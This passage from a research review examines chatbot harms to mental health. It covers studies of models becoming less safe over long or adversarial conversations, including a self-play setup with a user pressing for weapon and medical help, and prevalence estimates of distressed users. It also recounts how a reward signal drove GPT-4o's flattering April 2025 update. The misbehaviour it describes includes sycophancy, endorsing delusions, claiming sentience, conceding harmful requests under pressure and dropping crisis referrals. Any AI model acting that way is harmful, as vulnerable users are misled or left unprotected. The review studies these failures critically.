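behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the same behaviour ÷ 0.1) + error.

The outcome is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour stays the same. If longer histories did harm only by giving the model more examples of the behaviour to copy, β₂, the coefficient on that share, would capture the effect and β₁ would be close to zero.

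| Kind of reply from GPT-5.4 | Estimated effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Expresses friendship, romance or a unique bond | About 6 percentage points more common |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience | About 4 points more common |
| Discourages self-harm or violence | About 4 points less common |
| Sycophantic, such as praising the user | No detectable effect |
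| Facilitates self-harm or violence | No detectable effect |

This is the best evidence that longer histories can do harm beyond making a model repeat one bad habit. With more context, GPT-5.4 became less protective and more likely to play along with the user, but not detectably more likely to help someone cause harm. In the main test, it facilitated self-harm in none of its replies and violence in 0.7%.

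However, the equation leaves out some possible causes other than length, such as what the users wrote and differences between conversations. It also includes only one kind of concession at a time. If a hundred romantic replies made GPT-5.4 more likely to endorse a delusion, that would show up as an effect of length in the equation for delusional replies.

### A user who keeps asking

In a live conversation, a determined user can react to each reply and keep asking. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model talked to a copy of itself playing a user who never gives up on a harmful request. One request was for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other was about building a weapon. An automatic classifier labelled every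 reply safe or unsafe.

For shorter conversations, the researchers had both sides write two alternatives at every step, which produced a tree of 2,048 possible conversations. They built ten trees for each model and request. For longer conversations, they followed 2,500 single conversations per model and request. They measured length as depth, which counts messages rather than turns, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

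| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline is steep and appears in every row. But Salmani and Lewis warn that they did not set out to show that length alone causes it. In their experiment, the depth of the conversation, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies "all change together", and only the original request and the roles stay fixed.

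The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, but by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45 replies. If each extra message had lowered safety equally, most of the fall would have come after the sixth reply.

Early concessions could produce this kind of curve even if length had no effect. Suppose a model has the same chance of giving in at every reply, and once it gives in, all its later replies are unsafe. The share of safe replies would keep falling even though the model never became easier to persuade. For Llama's safe replies to the medical request to fall from 100% to 43% over five replies, the chance of giving in would have to be about 16% per reply, since 0.84 to the fifth power is about 0.42.

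This simple account predicts too many failures. By the fifty-first reply, almost no conversations would still be safe, but 22% of Llama's were. Llama must have been much less likely to give in during some conversations than others, or it must sometimes have recovered after giving in. Either way, the table does not show that a model becomes more likely to give in after refusing forty times.

After the first 30 or 40 messages, the classifier rated around half or more of the simulated user's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. More blatant requests therefore do not fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions remained in the context and encouraged more. They also point out that a harmless-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal. For example, "And how much of the second one?" would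 look safe to a classifier that was given only that message.

It is easy to mistake accumulating failures for a weakening model when a study scores whole conversations. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions and introduced the wrong options one at a time. Their score is the share of questions on which a model has kept the right answer at every turn so far:

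C_T = (1/n) × Σᵢ Πₜ 1(answer to question i at turn t is right).

The score is a product over turns 1 to T, so one wrong answer makes it zero. It can therefore fall with each suggestion even if the model is as likely to answer correctly after the last one as after the first.

The loss still matters. On questions based on the American medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once, and the average drop across models was 16.4 percentage points. Whether the model is getting weaker or has just had more chances to be wrong makes little difference to a patient who floats one theory after another, but it is central to deciding whether length causes the drop.

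Pressure can also change a reply almost immediately. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user followed a fixed script and so could not become more persuasive. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help in up to ten set phrases, and then changed the subject to medieval history. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start. After the first refusal, eight dropped the recommendation in at least half of their conversations.

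These chatbots changed course by their second reply in nearly every case, so a long history did not cause the change. The models also differed widely in how they responded to the same script. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the user's ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

Some chatbots still asked about the user's safety after dropping the recommendation. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2% of them. Nepal and colleagues consider it an open question how persistent a chatbot should be. Giving up after one refusal seems hard to defend, but a person who has declined a phone number nine times may learn more from being asked what puts them off calling than from being offered the number again.

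Some chatbots also became more careful again later. After the user changed the subject, Claude Opus 5.5 brought up outside help again in 76% of its conversations, and all the chatbots together did so in 54%. They had eleven more replies to do it in, so this doesn't show that each reply was more cautious. But a safeguard that disappears under pressure can evidently return when the pressure stops, even though the conversation is longer.

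### How much depends on the model

Given the same conversation history, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 changed in opposite directions on safety, so neither the length of a conversation nor its content alone determines whether a model will become less safe. Filler also had opposite effects on the refusals of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. In the study by Neergaard and colleagues, only one of the three small models became less accurate when misled for longer.

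Differences between models can also be much larger than the effect of length. In the main *DelusionEval* test, where every model received the same stretches of conversation, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's scored replies were delusional, compared with 70.0% of Grok 4.20's. If GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4 percentage points per 100 messages, it would take about 1,360 more messages to reach Grok 4.20's. The experiment stopped at 400 messages, so it is unknown whether the effect would continue at that rate.

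These results don't show that some models are immune. GPT-5.2 became safer with context in one study, while its successor GPT-5.4 became less safe in the other. The newer model may be worse in this respect, but the experiments also started from different points. Nicholls and colleagues compared a bare message with one that followed 50 turns, and those turns made it clear that Lee was unwell. In *DelusionEval*, the model usually had part of the conversation already, and the researchers had favoured stretches that made sense without what came before, so the extra messages added less new information.

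A model might therefore become safer as the first warning signs appear, then gradually less safe as the conversation grows longer. Claude's safety scores fit this pattern, since they were highest at the middle depth, but the evidence is weak because there were only twelve to fifteen replies at each depth. Following one model from an empty context to several hundred messages would settle the question, but neither study did this.

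Sustained pressure comes closest to a general weakness. All three models tested by Salmani and Lewis gave way to it, as did most of the 17 tested by Guo and colleagues, though to very different degrees. Even for a single model, the effect can depend on the kind of long conversation. On one set of real clinical cases, presenting the wrong options one at a time lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 2.3 percentage points when it had the right answer to defend, but by 29.5 points when the right answer was "none of the above".

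A good result for one version of a model does not reliably carry over to the next. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, the average number of times a user had to refuse the recommendation before the model stopped making it fell by about half.

On present evidence, models often become less safe as conversations get longer, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model. It is still uncertain how much of the decline comes from the model's own concessions. The most useful experiment would keep every message that a deluded user sent and replace the chatbot's indulgent replies with careful ones of the same length. If the model then stayed safe at the four-hundredth message, the indulgent replies would be the main cause of the decline. If it still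 got worse, the cause would have to be the user's messages or the amount of text.

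## How common these failures are and whether chatbots cause the harm

The number of users who show signs of distress, the number of poor replies and the number of people a chatbot has harmed are separate counts that are easy to confuse. A woman who tells ChatGPT that her neighbours are poisoning her, gets a careful answer and phones her doctor has shown signs of distress, but the chatbot has done nothing wrong. A man whose chatbot calls his mediocre poem a masterpiece has received a poor reply but probably come to no harm. The climber who drifted away from her club came to some harm, though she showed no distress and every reply she received looked fine.

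### Users who show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 what percentage of ChatGPT users show such signs in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts two of those percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026).

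| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the percentages did not change as ChatGPT grew, which is uncertain. Researchers were still relying on these percentages a year later. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) compared its own results with OpenAI's 2025 figures.

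One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The rows also cover only one week. The total for a year would be about the same if the same people show signs every week, but it could be many times larger if different people do.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the affected users write about as many messages as everyone else, only about one in seven of their messages shows such signs, so someone who read one at random would usually notice nothing. The fraction is smaller if they write more than average.

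None of these figures measures what ChatGPT did. A man with schizophrenia may count towards the 0.07% even if ChatGPT persuaded him to see his psychiatrist.

### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI cannot have clinicians read every conversation, so it has to use automatic detection. When an event is rare, even an excellent detector will flag mostly false alarms.

A detector with 99% sensitivity would flag 99 of every 100 users who show signs of psychosis or mania. If it also had 99% specificity, it would correctly ignore 99 of every 100 users who don't. If 0.07% of users show signs, a million users include 700 who do and 999,300 who don't. The detector would flag 693 of the 700, but also 1% of the others, or 9,993 people. Only 693 of its 10,686 alarms, about 6.5%, would be correct.

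In general, for a prevalence p, a sensitivity s and a specificity c,

share of alarms that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, since the detector already finds nearly everyone. The specificity matters far more.

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,993 | 6.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 41% |
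| 99.99% | 100 | 87% |

If a company with the 99% detector counted alarms, it would report that 1.07% of its users show signs, about fifteen times the true figure. It could subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would have to know the specificity very precisely. If the company assumes a specificity of 99% and the true value is 98.95%, the corrected estimate is 0.12% instead of 0.07%. If the true value is 99.07%, the estimate falls to zero.

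To measure specificity that precisely, people would have to label a great many ordinary conversations and agree on the labels, and clinicians often disagree. In a study by Morrin and colleagues, pairs of raters with clinical experience read reports of harm from chatbots and agreed in 70.8% of cases on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52). Many of the reports were brief, and full chat logs might be easier to judge.

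The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, mentioned earlier, was on ratings of replies, not users. If two clinicians err independently and equally often, that level of agreement means each is wrong in about 13% to 18% of cases. So a company that wants to know how often its chatbot replies badly faces the same difficulty as one that wants to count users in distress.

OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. It did not publish its detectors' error rates with the estimates. The 0.07% figure is therefore best read as a rough sign that the true share is well below 1%, and it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

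### Replies that fall short

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced poor replies in real use by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It again gave no starting rates, so it is unknown how many poor replies remained. On a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, but like OpenAI's other tests of hard cases, this one does not measure ordinary use.

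Independent tests have the same limitation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It checked for faults such as flattery, or failing to mention being an AI to someone who seems to think the model is a person. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how common the faults are in ordinary use, because the researchers searched 3.2 million messages for ones that had drawn bad replies and kept only checks that at least one older model had failed.

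### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

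A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe for distorted beliefs if, for example, Claude told the user they were right about a government plot.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for the other two risks was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these risks, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

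Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is mostly a coincidence, though Nicholls and colleagues describe the two rates as comparable. OpenAI estimated the share of users whose messages show signs of illness in a given week, while Anthropic estimated the share of conversations in which Claude's replies might distort someone's beliefs. A person who has twenty conversations a week has twenty chances to get a bad one, so the weekly share of Claude users affected could be well above 0.076%.

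The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, saying things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chat to report what happened.

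That argument is reasonable, but false alarms could push the figures the other way. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human rater's. A model that graded every moderate conversation as severe would pass that check and still greatly exaggerate the severe rate. The screening step also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study is more useful for finding where the problems are concentrated than for determining whether the rate is 0.05% or 0.1%.

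#### Change over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps most chats for only a limited time, so the team studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise began, but a change of model alone would not explain why the rise continued over several months. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left a thumbs down about broken code, and personal conversations would then have made up more of the sample.

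Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users seemed to have gone against their own values by acting on Claude's advice or adopting its moral judgments, and these users often expressed regret. So a company that watches its ratings may notice users who regret sending a text message, but it will probably miss users with delusions, who are often very happy with the conversation.

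### People who came to harm

Documented cases of harm are far fewer. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, the support group that helped collect the chat logs described earlier, has counted almost 300. For the study by Morrin and colleagues, clinicians examined 185 reports submitted to the group between August 2025 and February 2026, about half by users and half by people close to them. They judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown and 16.8% a job loss, and four described a death by suicide.

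These reports cannot show how common such harm is, because they came from people who believed a chatbot had done harm and nobody verified them. Medical records are less selective. Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis.

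Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company when lonely. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes mentioning potential harm clearly increased over time.

Both record searches probably missed many cases, because a case appears only if someone mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. People who never saw a clinician do not appear. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% of patients converges with OpenAI's estimates, which include the 0.01% of messages, but there is no reason to expect a share of patients over more than three years to match a share of messages. The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of their group, which matches another OpenAI estimate, also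 by coincidence.

### Pre-existing illness and people who seek out chatbots

Suppose a student who talks to ChatGPT every night becomes convinced that it is sending him coded instructions. He may have been about to fall ill anyway. The early stages of an illness may have made him withdraw from his friends and talk to a chatbot instead. Or the chatbot may have made him worse. More than one of these can be true, and a chatbot that turns a mild relapse into a severe one has done harm even if the person was already ill. (A broken step also mostly injures people who were unsteady to begin with.)

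Chatbots have so many users that some are certain to develop psychosis for unrelated reasons. If 20 in every 100,000 did so for the first time each year, that would be 180,000 people among 900 million users. Many of them would probably discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys suggesting that roughly a quarter to a half of respondents use chatbots for their mental health.

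Earlier mental illness is common among the known cases. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 54.7% of people writing about themselves mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Across all 185 reports, 32.4% mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. At Vanderbilt, 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

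Yet 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask new patients more questions about recent habits than they ask patients they have treated for years.

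There is also good evidence that vulnerable people use chatbots more often. Buck and Maheux surveyed about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Those who scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. But among people who had, 22.0% of the high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest. The high scorers were also more likely to use it for emotional support. Participants were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show whether heavy use raised the scores. The reverse is also plausible, since people with unusual or frightening experiences may well want someone to talk to at night.

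*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the illness came first. A 19-year-old man already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission" when he entered treatment. After six weeks of medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have helped sustain his delusions, but it did not start them.

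### Evidence that chatbots make things worse

The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in three who were previously healthy. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion. These judgments rest on clinical notes, so they partly reflect what the patients' doctors believed about the cause.

The timing of cases only weakly implicates particular products. The records of 24 of the 28 cases mention the chatbot use after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then. In the reports to the Human Line Project, harm mostly began between April and September 2025, around the time of OpenAI's sycophantic update and its expansion of memory. But the reports studied date from August 2025 onwards, so recent cases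 were probably more likely to be included.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines how users and chatbots influence each other by fitting a statistical model to the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users. In one version of the model, delusional messages from either side could make the other's later messages more delusional. A second version left out the chatbot's influence on the user and fitted the logs much worse. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was lower by about 1,494, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

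The paper concludes that chatbots influenced these users. This seems likely, but the comparison shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's. A user's worsening mania could produce some of the same pattern, because it would shape both the message the chatbot answers and the user's next one.

Experiments can rule out that kind of explanation, but so far they have used healthy people or no people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI, and confirming replies made them more certain of wrong answers. For example, someone might suspect that the rule is "even numbers" when it is really "any numbers in increasing order". If the AI offers only examples that fit both rules, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12, the person grows more confident but learns nothing about which is correct. Believing a wrong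 rule in a puzzle is far from psychosis, but the experiment shows that agreement can strengthen a false belief in a healthy person.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbot models with simulated users who imitated real people's Reddit posts. Some of those people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and others did not discuss mental health. Over 34-turn conversations, delusion-related language increased among simulated users based on the forum posters and stayed level or declined among the others. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot took account of how delusional the user's language had become.

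In the simulation, changing the chatbot's replies changed the outcome. But a language model that imitates five old posts may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a person would. The score measures how closely a text resembles posts from those forums, and a calm discussion of hallucinations might resemble them too. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims.

The causal evidence is stronger for emotional attachment than for psychosis, because the randomised trials described earlier showed that a chatbot's manner changes how attached people become. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Neither has been proved in patients, but the cases, chat logs and experiments all suggest that chatbots make some people's delusions worse, and it would be surprising if they did not. There is much weaker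 evidence that chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Doctors can give advice before researchers know whether chatbots cause the harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the Danish study, told Aarhus University that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Asking a patient about chatbot use takes little effort, and a conclusive trial could be years away.

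### Studies that could separate the explanations

Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Researchers could recruit several thousand young adults at elevated risk of psychosis, measure their symptoms every month and, with their consent, collect their chat logs. If chatbots make people worse, symptoms should tend to rise after months in which the chatbot endorsed someone's unusual beliefs. If illness leads people to use chatbots more, their symptoms should rise before their chatbot use does. The results could still be misleading if something else, such as several sleepless nights, led to both long conversations and delusions.

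A randomised trial would deal with that problem. No ethics committee would let researchers give a flattering chatbot to people at risk of psychosis, but a company with a safer model could release it to a random half of its users a few weeks early. People who were about to fall ill anyway, or who had sought out the chatbot because they were ill, would be equally common in both halves, so any difference in later illness would come from the model.

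The trial would need roughly two million people in each of its two groups to detect a 10% relative drop in a sign as rare as OpenAI's 0.07%. Only a few companies could run a trial that large. It would also need to measure illness outside the chat, for example through hospital admissions. Otherwise, a model that only made people less willing to mention their delusions would appear to have reduced them.

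Even then, the trial would compare one chatbot with another. To find out whether people at risk would be better off without a chatbot, researchers would have to ask a random group of them to stop using one. Zhao and colleagues did this with ordinary ChatGPT users, but a two-week study of 625 people is far too small to reveal an effect on psychosis.

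## Who found these failures first

Other people had thought of these harms before users, families and journalists publicised them in 2025. "Finding" a failure can mean predicting it, measuring it, recognising that it does serious harm, or acting on it, and different people may take each step. For example, a surveyor might predict from the drawings that a staircase will be slippery, a caretaker might count how many people slip, and a tenant's daughter might be the first to learn that someone has broken a hip, but the next tenant is no safer until the landlord fits a rail.

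The steps can also happen out of order. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of its chatbot's conversations while describing the problem as one of tone.

### Bing's long sessions

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of users. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes sessions in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, angrily ended chats when users questioned its answers, and pleaded for help. The chatbot also told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him.

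After a week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in "extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". The company suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft publicly described this form of imitation two and a half years before OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could degrade.

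Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. It reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was crude, but Microsoft could impose it without knowing exactly why long sessions went wrong. It would have prevented Allan Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT, but also long, productive programming sessions.

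According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft conducted several rounds of red teaming before the preview, and other testers looked for faults without trying to provoke harmful replies. But the company said it learned about "conversational drift" from the preview. It had written in February that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab".

Users of a popular product will often see a rare failure before the company does, even if the company tests competently. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A team that holds 1,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one failure, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A million ordinary conversations would include about a hundred failures. Testers are even less likely to find a failure that mostly affects people who are lonely or becoming ill, since a professional team may include few such people.

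Microsoft noticed that long conversations went wrong and acted within days, but it did not describe them as a danger to users and said it would explore raising the limits. The episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

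### Warnings about dependence and delusions

OpenAI had encountered emotional dependence even earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance.

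Some OpenAI employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the company's technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was looking back in 2025, when the harm was already public, but the tests and the policy change suggest that the claim is not just hindsight.

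OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT, included a section on emotional reliance, prompted partly by testers who seemed to be forming a connection with the model. One told it, "This is our last day together." According to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact*, the company thought such remarks seemed benign but called for further study. In a passage quoted by AllSides (2024), OpenAI also warned that a model's ability to remember details about a user created "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

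This was a good prediction. OpenAI followed it up with the MIT studies described earlier, so in this case the company measured the problem before journalists made it famous.

The clearest early warning about delusions came from outside the industry, in an August 2023 *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. He argued that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan's summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), Østergaard reasoned that a chatbot feels like a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict might unsettle someone vulnerable, particularly if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas.

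Østergaard had no verified cases, so he invented examples. One imaginary patient believed a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Another believed he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet. The second example closely resembles the case of Brooks, who thought he and ChatGPT had made a discovery that the world's safety depended on.

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard attributes the warning to a "gut feeling" after trying chatbots himself. Companies can't investigate every plausible hunch that is published, but a tester could easily have checked this one by telling a chatbot about the intelligence agency and reading the reply.

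### Emails to OpenAI and a shelved reminder

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar as something we should be paying attention to".

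These users gave OpenAI important evidence of a failure, but they thought something wonderful had happened. To recognise the failure, someone at the company had to read their delighted emails and suspect that the senders were unwell.

OpenAI had far more evidence in its own records, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

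The MIT studies came out in the same month. OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea from them of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside and returned to it months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

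A reminder to take a break does not need the same proof as a new drug, because if the correlation between heavy use and bad outcomes had turned out to be misleading, users would only have lost a second closing a message. The critics were right that the trial showed only a correlation, but OpenAI could also have shown the reminder to a random half of heavy users to find out whether it helped.

### The April 2025 update

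The next month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users quickly recognised as absurdly flattering. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

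An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal gives them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, so training favours flattery even though each signal's scores are the same as before. The switch happens when ratings pass a third of the total. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

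In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the company trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that the chatbot could get high scores from it too easily. He notes that thumbs-down ratings often point to a real mistake, but it is less clear who regularly gives a thumbs-up, or why.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a few that scored high on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The offline evaluations also looked good overall.

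The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model would do better in both training and testing. OpenAI also had no release test that tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022 and OpenAI itself had published guidelines against sycophancy in its models.

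#### What the testers noticed

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company relied on its numbers instead and released it. Lambert finds this understandable, because AI researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feelings, and OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider. OpenAI itself described the release as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article places before the release. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but gave the people making the decision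 only a vaguer warning. Even so, the employees' account suggests that the problem was better understood than the post-mortem implies.

#### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. According to the brief from Georgetown Law, another reported that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT was insisting that the user was a messenger from God. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

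This was fast, but the version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, also had problems with flattery. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

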